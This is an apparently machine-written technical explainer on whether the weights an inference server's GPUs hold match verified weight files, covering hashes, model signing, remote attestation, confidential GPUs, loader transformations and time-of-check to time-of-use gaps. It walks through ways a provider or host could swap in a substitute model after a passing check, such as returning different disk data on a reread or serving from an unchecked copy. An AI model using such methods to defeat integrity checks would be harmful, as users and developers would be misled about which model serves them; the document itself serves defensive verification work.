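# Verified weight files and the weights a GPU actually holds

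## How model weights travel from storage to the GPU

The weights of a large language model are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model combines with its input to produce text. Developers save them in weight files, and a large model usually fills many files, called shards. To run the model, an operator copies the weights from these files into the memory of one or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. The model uses these copies, called the resident weights, to produce every answer.

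Operators normally check which model a server has by computing a digest of each weight file, a short fixed-length value that identifies its contents, and comparing it with a reference value, typically one that the developer published. A match is evidence only about the bytes they read from the file at that time. Software then moves the weights through several other places in the machine before the model gives its first answer, and different people and programs have access at each.

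### Who needs to know which weights are running

Users of a hosted model are in the weakest position to check which weights are running, because they send text to a provider's server and receive text back. The provider saves money if it runs a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list what a provider could run in place of the model it advertises: a smaller model from the same family, a version with its numbers rounded to 8 bits (quantization), a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. They trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from the outputs of 8-bit versions of the same models, but accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but four of the eleven services they surveyed in March 2025 exposed none. A provider can also recognise well-known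 benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model.

Outside auditors often see no more than end users do. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes them as working through the same fixed interface, with no control over sampling and no access to internal logs. This is a problem for an auditor who approved one version, because the approval doesn't apply to a server that has since switched to another. For public grant evaluation, where this problem arises, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points to a Microsoft Azure service with a publicly verifiable policy that names the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt.

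Developers have a similar need when their model runs on someone else's machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider, and assumes that none of them trusts the others. Most of the paper concerns secrecy, since the model owner wants to keep the weights from the provider. Verifying which weights are running is mainly a matter of integrity, which means checking whether anyone has altered or replaced them. A system can protect secrecy without protecting integrity. For example, an operator who cannot read an encrypted model may still be able to substitute an older encrypted copy.

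### The path through the machine

A model with 70 billion parameters of 2 bytes each occupies 140 GB, so eight GPUs sharing it equally would each hold 17.5 GB. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is about this size. jsulz's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct bigtensor*, a copy merged into a single file, has 70.6 billion parameters in a 2-byte format. The model more commonly comes as 30 shards of between 4 and 5 GB, according to PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) used a server with eight 80 GB GPUs for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's H100. On that server, the weights would take up less than a quarter of each GPU's memory and leave the rest for working data. The equal split is a simplification, since loading software often cuts the large matrices into slices but puts a full copy of some small tensors on every GPU.

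The weights start in **storage**, on a local disk or on a file server across a network. When a program reads a file, the operating system copies the contents into main memory in small blocks called pages and keeps them there, in the **page cache**, in case another program needs them. If memory runs short, the operating system may discard pages and read them from storage again later. This is likely with the 140 GB model. Gu and colleagues gave each guest on their test machines 64 GB of system memory, less than half of what the model would need, so a program that read all 30 shards twice on such a system would fetch most of the bytes from storage twice.

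The loading program then loads the weights into its own **process memory**. It can copy them there or use memory mapping, which makes the file appear as memory and reads each part only when the program accesses it. The program determines from the file where each tensor (a block of numbers, such as one weight matrix) begins and ends, splits the tensors into portions for the eight GPUs, and sometimes converts the numbers to another format.

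From there the data crosses PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. On an ordinary server, the GPU can fetch data from main memory by direct memory access, without involving the processor. On a server that protects its memory from the host, the GPU cannot read the program's private memory this way, so the driver places an encrypted copy in a **bounce buffer**, a region of shared memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU decrypts the data and writes it to **GPU memory**.

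Finally, **compute kernels**, the programs that run on the GPU, read the resident weights and multiply them by the model's working data. They repeat this for every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. In a model that uses all its parameters each time, one pass reads the full 140 GB, so a change to the resident weights affects every later token.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function maps input of any length to a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for weight files, returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same digest. Guessing a different input with a given digest would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and finding any two inputs that share a digest would take about 2¹²⁸, so both are infeasible. If H(x) = r, where H is the hash function, x is the bytes the checker read and r is the reference value, the checker can safely conclude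 that x equals the bytes from which someone computed r. In the running example, 30 digests totaling 960 bytes are enough to identify all 140 GB.

The conclusion applies only to x. If the loading program later reads the file again and gets x′, the earlier comparison gives no information about x′.

A digest does not identify its publisher. Anyone can compute one, and an attacker who can replace a weight file on a website can often replace the digest beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem. The publisher signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

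Model signing combines hashes with digital signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which the publisher lists every file of a model with its hash and signs the whole list once. The list can include configuration files and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as well as the weights, so an attacker cannot swap one listed file without detection. NVIDIA signs model versions in this format. The format accepts keys from a company's own certificate system, self-signed certificates and bare keys, so a valid signature is only as convincing as the checker's reason for believing the key belongs to the publisher.

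Maruseac and colleagues say end users also benefit from verification, because they gain confidence that the models they are running are unmodified. But verification checks files, so it justifies that confidence only if the weights in GPU memory came from the same bytes.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, one machine gives another believable evidence about its own state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles. The attester produces the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values and applies a policy to it. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for instance, whether to send confidential data to the attester. Manufacturers usually supply the reference values and vouch for the hardware key that signs the evidence.

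In practice the evidence is often an attestation report, a signed list of measurements, each a digest of some code, configuration or data. Machines can take these measurements in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel before starting that, and a verifier who trusts the read-only code can follow the chain upwards. The chain covers only what some component measured. Model weights normally arrive after the machine has booted, so their digest appears in the evidence only if later software computes and records it.

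The server in the running example is a composite device, as Birkholz and colleagues use the term. Its processor and GPUs each produce evidence, and the verifier has to judge all of it. The relying party might be a user who wants assurance about the model, or it might be the developer. In one of the document's use cases, a manufacturer releases a machine learning model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after attestation succeeds.

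Sometimes the attester obtains a result from the verifier and presents it to relying parties itself. If it keeps that result and presents it again later, the relying party learns what state the machine was in when the verifier examined it, rather than its current state.

### Confidential VMs and confidential GPUs

A virtual machine (VM) is a computer that software creates inside a physical one, and the program that manages it, the hypervisor, can normally read and write all of its memory. A confidential VM is one whose memory the processor protects from the host. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. As Gu and colleagues describe it, an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses a separate temporary key for each confidential VM to encrypt its data on the way to main memory. The processor also supplies attestation reports for the VM. The protection covers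 only the VM's private memory, so the VM has to encrypt or check whatever passes through disks and network cards.

A confidential GPU extends this boundary to the accelerator by running in a mode that blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA signed, and the mode disables performance counters and hardware debugging access. One confidential VM can use all eight GPUs of a server, as the running example requires. Traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, is encrypted on Blackwell but not on Hopper.

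Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted while they are in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they are. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext for the GPU to process them, and the NVIDIA white paper, which covers both generations, describes the GPU decrypting data on arrival and then processing it. The plaintext account is more credible, because Asad and Grunseid measured speed and explicitly assumed the security guarantee. The GPU therefore keeps the host away from the weights in its memory by controlling access to that memory, and encryption protects the weights only on the way there.

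| Stage | Weights in the running example | Protection from the host on a confidential system |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 30 weight files, 140 GB | None by default; the VM must check or decrypt the files |
| Page cache | Copies of file contents, as many as fit | Private memory of the confidential VM |
| Process memory | Tensors, in portions for eight GPUs | Private memory of the confidential VM |
| Bounce buffer | Encrypted pieces in transit | Encryption only; the host can reach the buffer |
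| GPU memory | 17.5 GB of plaintext per GPU | Access control by the confidential GPU |

### Who or what could change the weights

The host operator controls the physical machine, its operating system and the hypervisor. On an ordinary server, the operator can reach the weights at every stage. On a confidential system, the operator is outside the confidential VM but can still replace files in storage and interfere with the bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues also assume an operator who can load different firmware onto a GPU, move a GPU from one VM to another, or unplug it. Attestation and encryption are meant to expose or defeat such interference, but neither can stop the operator from shutting the service down.

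**Software or an administrator inside the confidential VM** can access the weights despite the encryption, because the VM handles them in plaintext. The VM also has full privileges to configure the GPU, and Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the VM undermines the integrity of the confidential GPU as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list possible ways to compromise the VM, including bugs in the code that parses model parameters, flaws in the Linux kernel or in libraries such as PyTorch, and a compromised environment for building the VM's software. A provider that rents a confidential VM from a cloud company is already its administrator, so it can run an 8-bit substitute without breaking in, and the VM's protection then keeps the cloud company from seeing the substitution.

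**Someone who can disturb the hardware or memory** may alter bits without going through any software that checks them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that trusted execution environments (protected environments such as confidential VMs) are designed to protect against software attackers, so anyone relying on one has to assess the physical surroundings separately. NVIDIA's threat model, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, covers basic physical attacks, such as inserting a device on the PCIe bus to read traffic, but not sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues count opening the chip package to probe the GPU's memory as a sophisticated attack, and think the attempt would probably destroy the chip.

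**Honest mistakes** can put the wrong weights on a GPU. Cai and colleagues mention providers who reroute requests to a different variant of a model when the usual one is under heavy load. An operator might also point the loading program at last month's checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), or update the files on only seven of eight machines. File checks can miss a stale checkpoint because it isn't corrupt. Its digest matches the reference value for the old version, and the developer's signature on it is genuine. The operator will notice only by comparing the digest with the reference value for the version that was supposed to be running.

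## What it means for the GPU to hold the same weights as the file

Suppose an operator has hashed all 30 weight files of the 70-billion-parameter model, matched every digest to its reference value and started the server, and now wants to know whether the eight GPUs are computing with the developer's model. Hashing the 17.5 GB on any one GPU would not answer this, because the digest would match none of the 30 reference values even if nothing had gone wrong. Loading software routinely rearranges weights and often changes the numbers too. The operator therefore has to define "the same weights" before checking whether a GPU holds them.

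### Four kinds of sameness

Two weight files have **identical file bytes** if they agree in every byte, including the header that lists the tensors. Comparing file digests checks exactly this, so it also rejects harmless differences. For example, renaming one tensor changes the header and therefore the digest.

Two sets of weights have **identical tensor values** if they contain the same tensors, regardless of packaging. *BrainSurgery* (2026), a paper on editing model weights with short scripts, describes a comparison of this kind, which lists the tensor names that appear on only one side, then compares the shape, number type and values of the rest. The single-file copy of Llama 3.3 70B and the 30-shard version can pass this test although their files have no digest in common. One repository can contain both forms. According to the source code of vLLM, an open-source inference engine (a program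 that loads a model and answers requests with it), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 comes with both sharded files and a consolidated file, and loading both breaks the engine. An operator who hashes only one copy may pick the one the engine ignores. A checker also has to choose between comparing numbers and comparing bytes, because zero and negative zero are equal as numbers but have different bit patterns.

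Resident weights are **equal after a declared transformation** if they are exactly what a stated procedure T produces from the tensors in the file. The statement must specify everything that affects the result, such as the engine version, the number type, the number of GPUs and the order of the numbers in memory. Without such a statement, any weights would qualify, because some function turns any set of weights into any other. "Quantized to 8 bits" is too loose, because many different results fit the description. The relying party also has to accept T. A user who paid for the 16-bit model can still object to an 8-bit conversion that the provider declared.

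The last kind of sameness concerns which tensors the GPU uses. **The tensors that the kernels read** are those at the memory addresses from which the GPU's programs fetch weights while answering a request. None of the other three kinds guarantees this one, because a tensor can have exactly the right contents and never be used to answer a request.

### Five premises between the digest and the answer

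The inference from "the file's digest matched" to "the GPU computes with that model" relies on five premises. Let x be the bytes the checker hashed and x′ the bytes the loading program read.

1. The loading program read the bytes that the checker hashed, so x′ = x.
2. The program transformed them faithfully and produced T(x′).
3. The transfer delivered that result to GPU memory.
4. GPU memory kept it unchanged for as long as the model served.
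5. The kernels read these tensors as their weights, and no others.

If all five conditions hold, the GPU computes with T(x), and the matching digest shows that x is the developer's file. If any one fails, that conclusion no longer follows, even with strong evidence for the other four.

The first premise is that the loader read the hashed bytes. The host operator, an administrator inside the confidential VM, or a wrong directory in the loader's settings can break this premise. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) states it as a formal condition that the bytes reaching the inference library must equal the verified bytes. The system first requires the set of file names to match an approved list exactly. It then hashes each file's contents in memory and builds the tensors from those same in-memory objects, without reopening the files. This is good support for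 the premise, but it doesn't show what the inference library does with the tensors afterwards.

*The transformation was faithful.* Anyone who writes, builds or configures the loading software can break this premise, including a provider who runs its own confidential VM. An innocent error can also break it. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* documentation, which covers small add-on weight sets, warns that if an operator declares the wrong layout for certain adapters, vLLM loads the weights into the wrong places and produces garbage without reporting an error. Every file digest would still match. vLLM has a check that stops loading if some parameter received no weights from the files, but it compares names rather than values, and according to vLLM's source code it is off by default for quantized models.

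*The transfer delivered the result.* The host operator, or someone with physical access to the server, could interfere with the transfer. In the usual arrangement, a processor checks the weights before they cross to the GPU that uses them. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, object to this because the data moves after the check. They propose computing the digests on the GPU instead.

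The GPU holds the same weights as the file only if its memory has stayed unchanged since the weights were loaded. Software inside the confidential VM can overwrite the loaded weights, and hardware faults can corrupt them. *BadEngram* (2026) studies backdoors in models with a separate memory component. Its verifier accepted a signed, unmodified checkpoint, then rejected the same checkpoint after the attack, flagging exactly the six altered tensors. According to the paper, the verifier does not detect changes made at runtime after verification. A tensor's location in memory also does not show which version of the weights it contains, because when an operator reloads a model, vLLM copies the new values into the storage that the old ones occupied.

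*The kernels read these tensors and no others.* The inference engine decides which addresses the kernels use, so this premise depends on the engine and on whoever controls it. An administrator inside the VM can make all five premises false.

### Why the resident bytes differ when nothing is wrong

*Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) lists seven operations that vLLM applies to a weight tensor on its way to the GPU. vLLM fuses tensors that belong together, transposes or reshapes them, selects the part it needs, and slices that part for the individual GPU. It then copies the slice into a temporary buffer, processes it for the kernel, and copies the result into its final place. The first four operations move numbers without changing them. Quantization and padding happen in the processing step.

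This division matters for checking because the first four operations can be recorded. To work out which slices each GPU needs, Hao and colleagues run vLLM's loading code on a dummy tensor that has a shape but no data, and they record every operation. The record, which they call a sharding plan, in effect lists the first four operations, so anyone with the file and the plan can compute what each slice should contain. They call the plan correct by construction, which is true in the sense that it reproduces whatever vLLM's loading code does, including any bugs. The recording fails for any loader that inspects the values while it loads.

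Splitting a model across GPUs can leave several of them with copies of the same weights. In vLLM's loader for the bitsandbytes quantization library, each of eight GPUs normally takes an equal run of rows or columns, so from a matrix with 8,192 rows the fourth GPU would take rows 3,073 to 4,096. But many models have fewer key and value heads (parts of the attention mechanism) than there are GPUs. Hao and colleagues note that two GPUs can then hold different query weights but identical key and value weights. With mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, vLLM can leave the experts that a GPU doesn't need on disk, so part of a verified file may never enter the process. With load balancing switched on, vLLM can also store some experts more than once.

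vLLM also converts the weights as it loads them if the file's number type differs from the one configured for the model. vLLM's documentation page *Online Quantization* describes a larger change, in which a single option makes the engine convert a 16-bit model to 8 or 4 bits during loading. The engine can use one scale (the factor that turns stored numbers back into weights) for a whole tensor, or one for each block of 128 by 128 numbers. It can also take certain checkpoints that are already quantized, convert them back and quantize them again in a different format. AMD's *Online quantization guide*, for the company's ATOM engine, notes that the conversion happens in memory and leaves the source checkpoint on disk unchanged. An operator who hashes the files before and after loading will therefore get the expected digests both times, although the GPU holds different numbers.

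Even if the published file is already 8-bit, the GPU can hold different bytes from the file. If the query, key and value matrices each have their own scale, vLLM's code for 8-bit floating-point files may have to requantize them to a shared one, because the kernel accepts a single scale per tensor. The code then transposes the result. On GPUs without hardware support for this format, it uses a different kernel and prepares the weights differently. The same file can therefore produce different bytes on two generations of GPU.

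The GPU's weights can also differ from the file for two reasons unrelated to the kernels. Many models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score candidate tokens at the end, and the file may store these tied weights once while the engine keeps two copies. An operator can also merge an adapter into the base model before serving it, and the resident weights then match neither the base file nor the adapter file.

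Other engines face the same variety. LMSYS (2026) describes a redesign of the SGLang engine that separates checkpoint interpretation, weight loading, post-processing and kernel execution. The redesign is meant to make maintenance easier, but it would also give a checker a definite point, after loading and before post-processing, at which to take a digest.

At least on some machines, the GPU can use the file's own bytes. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) reports a method for Apple's Metal graphics interface in which the GPU works directly on memory-mapped weight files. The method needs a one-time conversion into a suitable layout, which here produced 2,506 files. Mapping these files and preparing them for the GPU then takes 1.37 seconds. The converted files need new reference values, but their bytes have the same layout on disk and in use. With a private mapping of 60 GB, however, macOS silently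 made a separate copy of 58 GB. A server whose GPUs have their own memory always has to make a copy.

### A 4×4 matrix on two GPUs

To see how these changes affect digests, suppose a weight file contains one 4×4 matrix in a 2-byte format, 32 bytes in all. The first GPU takes rows 1 and 2, the second takes rows 3 and 4, and the engine converts the weights to 8-bit integers between −127 and 127. It sets the scale to the largest absolute value divided by 127, then divides each weight by the scale and rounds. The numbers below are far larger than real weights to keep the arithmetic simple.

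| Row | GPU | Weights in the file | Split first, then convert | Convert first, then split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 127, −64, 10, 32 | 127, −64, 10, 32 | 64, −32, 5, 16 |
| 2 | First | 50, 6, −90, 4 | 50, 6, −90, 4 | 25, 3, −45, 2 |
| 3 | Second | 254, −20, 60, 100 | 127, −10, 30, 50 | 127, −10, 30, 50 |
| 4 | Second | −36, 8, 142, −200 | −18, 4, 71, −100 | −18, 4, 71, −100 |

If the engine splits the matrix first, the largest value on the first GPU is 127, so its scale is 1 and every weight there is stored exactly. The largest value on the second GPU is 254, so its scale is 2. If the engine converts first, the whole matrix gets a scale of 2. The weight 127 becomes 63.5, which rounds to 64, and the GPU will treat it as 128. Both procedures are valid 8-bit conversions of the same verified file, but they leave different bytes on the first GPU and, for one weight, a different value.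 vLLM's bitsandbytes loader splits first and quantizes each slice on its GPU, whereas a developer who publishes an 8-bit file has converted first. With a scheme like the one in the table, the number of GPUs can affect the weights' values as well as their arrangement.

Each of these stages has its own digest, and a checker can predict some of them.

| What someone hashes | Size in the example | Is the digest computable in advance? |
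|---|---|---|
| The weight file | 32 bytes and a header | Yes, and developers often publish it |
| The matrix alone, in an agreed order | 32 bytes | Yes, from the file |
| Each GPU's slice before conversion | 16 bytes per GPU | Yes, from the file and the split |
| The encrypted slice in a bounce buffer | 16 bytes or more per GPU | No, because the key is new for each session |
| Each GPU's 8-bit numbers and scale | 8 bytes and a 4-byte scale per GPU | Only by repeating the exact conversion |
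| Each GPU's whole memory block, with padding | Depends on the kernel | Only if the padding has known contents |

A checker can also hash the list of per-GPU digests to get a single value for the server, which is predictable if every digest in the list is. The checker must include the scale in what it hashes. The second GPU's eight integers represent weights twice as large with a scale of 2 as with a scale of 1, but a digest of the integers alone is the same for both. The order of the numbers also affects the digest, so transposing a slice changes its digest even though the numbers in it stay the same.

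The number of reference values for resident weights therefore grows quickly. Suppose a developer wants to support 2, 4 or 8 GPUs, the four main conversion schemes in vLLM's documentation and two generations of GPU. If every configuration gives different bytes, the developer needs (2 + 4 + 8) × 4 × 2 = 112 per-GPU digests for one version of one engine. The next version may invalidate them. Spoczynski and Melara describe the general problem, in which each transformation of a model requires a new measurement and a new signature.

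There are two ways to avoid publishing such a list. The checker can repeat the transformation and compute the expected digests as needed, which requires the weights and, for some conversions, the same type of GPU. Or the checker can trust the software that performed the transformation, but then the evidence has to cover that software. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) takes a simpler approach. The publisher hashes the model's tensors in GPU memory and signs the digests, for the whole model or layer by layer, and the user recomputes them after loading. This works when the user's tensors have the same bytes as the publisher's. If the user's engine quantized the weights first, the digests wouldn't match even though the user had the right model.

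### Three hard cases

**A verified copy that sits idle.** Each of the eight GPUs holds 17.5 GB of correct 16-bit weights. Suppose the operator also loads an 8-bit version of the model, which takes 8.75 GB per GPU, so the two copies use 26.25 GB of the 80 GB available. Hashing the 16-bit copy gives the correct result, and the first four premises are true of that copy. But if the kernels read the 8-bit copy, users get answers from the 8-bit model. Hashing the 16-bit copy more often, or with a stronger hash function, doesn't reveal this. It can happen by accident, for instance when an operator loads a new version next to the old one and forgets to redirect the requests.

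Software that checks its own code has a similar weakness. In *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji showed that such programs rely on the processor executing the same code they read, and that whoever controls the operating system can make this false. In response, *Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* reported that a program can detect this attack by modifying its own code. This suggests that a check can succeed if it depends on what the processor executes. For a GPU, the equivalent would be a check that depends on what the kernels compute, or evidence about the software that chooses the addresses they use.

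A LoRA adapter makes a model behave as if a large weight matrix W were W + BA, where B and A are two small matrices. An engine can apply the adapter separately at request time, without changing W. In the 4×4 example, an adapter whose product BA is 200 in the bottom right corner and 0 everywhere else cancels the weight −200, but every digest of the base weights still matches.

The base model satisfies the first four premises here, but the fifth fails on the phrase "and no others". Whether the weights match also depends on the request, since vLLM lets each request name an adapter and can process requests for the base model and several adapters in parallel. If the operator has enabled runtime updates, vLLM can load new adapters while it serves, or replace one with different weights under the same name. Its documentation advises against enabling this in production outside an isolated, fully trusted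 environment. A checker therefore needs a digest for the base model, a digest for each permitted adapter, and evidence of which adapter, if any, applied to the request. Spoczynski and Melara also call for a cryptographic binding between base and adapter.

**Some conversions are not deterministic.** Equality after a declared transformation T only works if T always gives the same result from the same file. A conversion may use randomly chosen sample data, or add numbers in parallel in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the last digits of a sum. Two correct runs can then leave different resident weights, with completely different digests. In the small example, the choice of rounding rule also changes the result, since 63.5 becomes 64 under the usual rule and 63 if the engine drops the fraction.

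A checker could accept any result that is close enough, but a digest can't measure closeness, so the checker would have to compare the weights themselves. Accepting close results would also let a dishonest operator choose whether to round each weight up or down, which is up to 70 billion choices in the running example. It is better to convert the weights once, save the result as a new weight file and publish its digest. The random step then happens before the check, and every server can load the same converted numbers. Someone still has to vouch that the converted file came from the original model, since running the conversion again would not reproduce it.

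## The window between checking a weight file and using it

The checker and the loader are usually separate programs that each read the weight file, so the loader can easily read different bytes from the ones that were hashed. The interval between the two reads is called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If the data changes in that interval, the changed data reaches the GPU unchecked, and the operator's records still show a match.

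### One path, opened twice

The usual sequence has four steps:

1. The checker opens a weight file by its path, reads it from start to end and computes the digest.
2. It compares the digest with the reference value, closes the file and reports a match.
3. The loader opens the same path.
4. The loader reads the contents and builds tensors from them.

The operating system handles steps 1 and 3 as unrelated requests. It looks up which file a path refers to each time a program opens that path, so the loader can get a different file even if nobody altered the one the checker read.

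Ordinary maintenance can change which files the loader opens after the check. Careful programs update a file by writing the new version under a temporary name and then renaming it into place, so that programs already reading the old version aren't disturbed. If an automated download does this to a shard between steps 2 and 3, the loader opens the new shard. Operators also often keep each model version in its own directory and mark the current one with a symbolic link, a file that points to another path. Changing that link redirects all 30 paths at once. If an administrator changes it while the loader is halfway through, 15 shards may come from one version and 15 from another. The loader would probably report no error, because two checkpoints of the same model have the same tensor names and shapes.

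A program can avoid both problems by keeping the file open after hashing it and loading from the open file instead of the path. This ensures that the loader reads the same file that was hashed, but someone with write access can still overwrite its contents in place.

Shared network storage increases the number of people who can change a weight file between the check and its use. Suppose eight servers load the same 30 files from one file server. A check on one server covers only the bytes that server received. The other seven read the files separately, and between reads, anyone with write access from any machine, or the file server's administrator, can change them.

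Operators may also save the result of a check and reuse it. Spoczynski and Melara point out that long hashing times encourage this, but that a saved result becomes stale if someone modifies the model afterwards, and that attackers may target the saved results. A simple cache might recognise a file by its path, size and modification time, which can all stay the same when the contents change. A file's owner can set its modification time to any value, and someone who edits the disk beneath the file system changes no metadata.

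### What memory mapping promises

A program that memory-maps a file can open it long before reading it, because mmap, the Linux call that creates the mapping, doesn't have to read any of the file. The kernel reads a page from storage only when the program accesses a page that isn't already in the page cache. Pages are 4 KB on most servers, so a 4.67 GB shard has about 1.1 million of them, and the kernel may read them at very different times.

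According to the Linux manual's *mmap(2)* page, a program can close a file as soon as `mmap` returns, and the mapping stays valid. An optional flag makes the kernel read the file ahead of time, but the call doesn't fail if the kernel cannot fill the whole mapping, so a successful call is not evidence that the kernel has read the file.

The program has to choose between a shared and a private mapping. With a shared mapping, anything the program writes to the memory is visible to other processes that map the file, and the kernel also writes it to the file. A private mapping is copy-on-write, so the program gets its own copy of a page when it first writes to that page, and the file doesn't change. According to the manual, it is "unspecified" whether a program with a private mapping sees changes that others make to the file after the mapping exists.

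Lokier (2003), in *Re: mmap(MAP_PRIVATE) question*, a reply on the Linux developers' mailing list, explained that in practice a private mapping uses the same page-cache copy of a page as a shared mapping until the program writes to that page. Another process's change to the file may therefore appear in the program's memory straight away, though on some processors the program might instead see a mixture of old and new data. The current manual gives no stronger guarantee.

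| State of a page in a private mapping | What the program reads after the file changes |
|---|---|
| The program has not accessed it | The contents at first access, normally the new bytes |
| The program has only read it | Possibly the new bytes, through the page cache |
| The kernel has since dropped it from memory | Whatever storage returns at the next access |
| The program has written to it | The program's own copy |

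Loaders normally only read their weights, so the last row rarely applies to them. Linux once had a flag meant to block writes to a mapped file, but the kernel now ignores it because it allowed denial-of-service attacks. A program can find out which pages of a mapping are in memory, but this doesn't show whether the kernel has dropped a page and read it again since the file was checked.

A program that hashes a shard through a mapping and then copies the tensors from the same mapping reads every page twice. Using one mapping for both steps protects against a replaced file or a changed link, but the mapped bytes can still change between the two reads.

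### When the host controls the disk

This window matters most for a confidential VM. The host can't access the VM's page cache, but the VM's disk is usually virtual, and the host answers every read request to it.

Suppose the VM has 64 GB of memory and hashes the 140 GB model. All 30 digests match, but by then the kernel has discarded pages of the shards it read earlier. It can discard them without writing them back because they are clean, meaning that nothing in the VM has modified them, and it assumes the disk still has the same data. When the loader asks for the first shard, the kernel reads it from the disk again. At least 76 GB must cross from the host twice. The real amount is probably close to 140 GB, since the pages the loader needs first are the most likely to be gone, and reading them back pushes out others.

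The kernel doesn't check the second copy against the first. It kept no digest of the discarded pages, and on an ordinary disk the data would normally be the same. A host that returned the developer's weights during the hash can return something else during the load. Nothing looks wrong from inside the VM, since no program wrote to the file, and its name, size and modification time are the same. The VM's digest is also correct, but it describes data that the VM no longer has.

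More memory makes a second read less likely but doesn't rule it out. A VM with 256 GB could keep all 140 GB in its page cache, but the loader also needs memory for its own copies of the tensors, and the kernel may discard clean pages to free space. Encrypting the disk with a key that only the VM holds stops the host from substituting contents of its choice. But ordinary disk encryption doesn't check whether a block is current, so the host could still return an older encrypted version of the same block.

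### How long the window stays open

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing the language model GPT2-XL on a processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. They list the model at 8,623 MB. At the resulting rate of 332 MB per second, hashing 140 GB would take about 7 minutes. This estimate is rough because the hashed file may have been smaller. GPT2-XL's 1.61 billion parameters would occupy only 6.4 GB at 4 bytes each. If the 26 seconds refer to a file of that size, hashing 140 GB would take more than 9 minutes.

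Other estimates are lower. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to compute SHA-256 digests for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB. That implies 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or 50 to 101 seconds for the 140 GB, although they also estimate several minutes for a single 100 GB model. Much of the difference from the earlier figure may come from the hash function, since Gan and Ghodsi note that modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for SHA-256. An operator can also hash the 30 shards in parallel if the storage is fast enough.

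This example uses the 7-minute estimate, with a loader that starts as soon as the checker finishes and reads at an assumed 2 GB per second.

| Time (min:s) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The checker starts on shard 1 |
| 0:14 | The checker finishes shard 1 and moves on |
| 7:02 | The checker finishes shard 30 and reports a match, and the loader opens shard 1 |
| 7:04 | The loader finishes shard 1, 6 min 50 s after its check |
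| 8:12 | The loader finishes shard 30, 70 s after its check |

The window is longest for the data the checker read first. Let H be the time to hash the model, L the time to load it, and D any delay between the two. The loader reads the first byte H + D after the checker does, and the last byte D + L after. At steady speeds the average window is D + (H + L)/2, here 246 seconds. Hashing in 50 seconds instead of 422 reduces the average to 60 seconds, and instant hashing would still leave 35 seconds. If the operator relies on a result saved yesterday, D is 24 hours, and H and L hardly matter.

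A shorter window reduces the risk of accidents, such as an automated update arriving between the check and the load. It gives little protection against a malicious host, which can return different data when the file is read again for loading, whether that happens a second or a day after the check.

### How common loaders read the file

Safetensors is a widely used format for weight files. Each file starts with a header listing the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor, and the numbers follow. The safetensors library normally memory-maps the file and rejects a malformed header, but the format contains no digests of the tensors, so a file with altered numbers and an intact header still loads. The library can also build tensors from bytes already in the program's memory, which suits verification because the program can hash those same bytes first. The inference engine vLLM has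 offered both approaches, mapping the file or reading all of it into memory before loading.

PyTorch's torch.load copies the weights into process memory by default and memory-maps the file only on request. Copying is safer because changes to the file after loading can't affect the copy. But if the program computes the digest from an earlier read, copying doesn't protect against changes made between the two reads.

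Spoczynski and Melara designed their framework partly to eliminate this gap, but their sample code for a verified PyTorch loader still has it. The code reads the weight file into main memory and computes its digest on a GPU for speed. It then passes the file's path to torch.load, so PyTorch reads the file again and builds the model from the second read, which the code hasn't checked. Passing the bytes already in memory to torch.load as a file-like object would solve this.

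Their sample code for saving a checkpoint has the same gap on the publisher's side. It writes the weights to disk, reopens the file, hashes its contents and signs the digest. If someone changes the file after it is written but before it is hashed, the developer signs the changed version, and every user's check will succeed.

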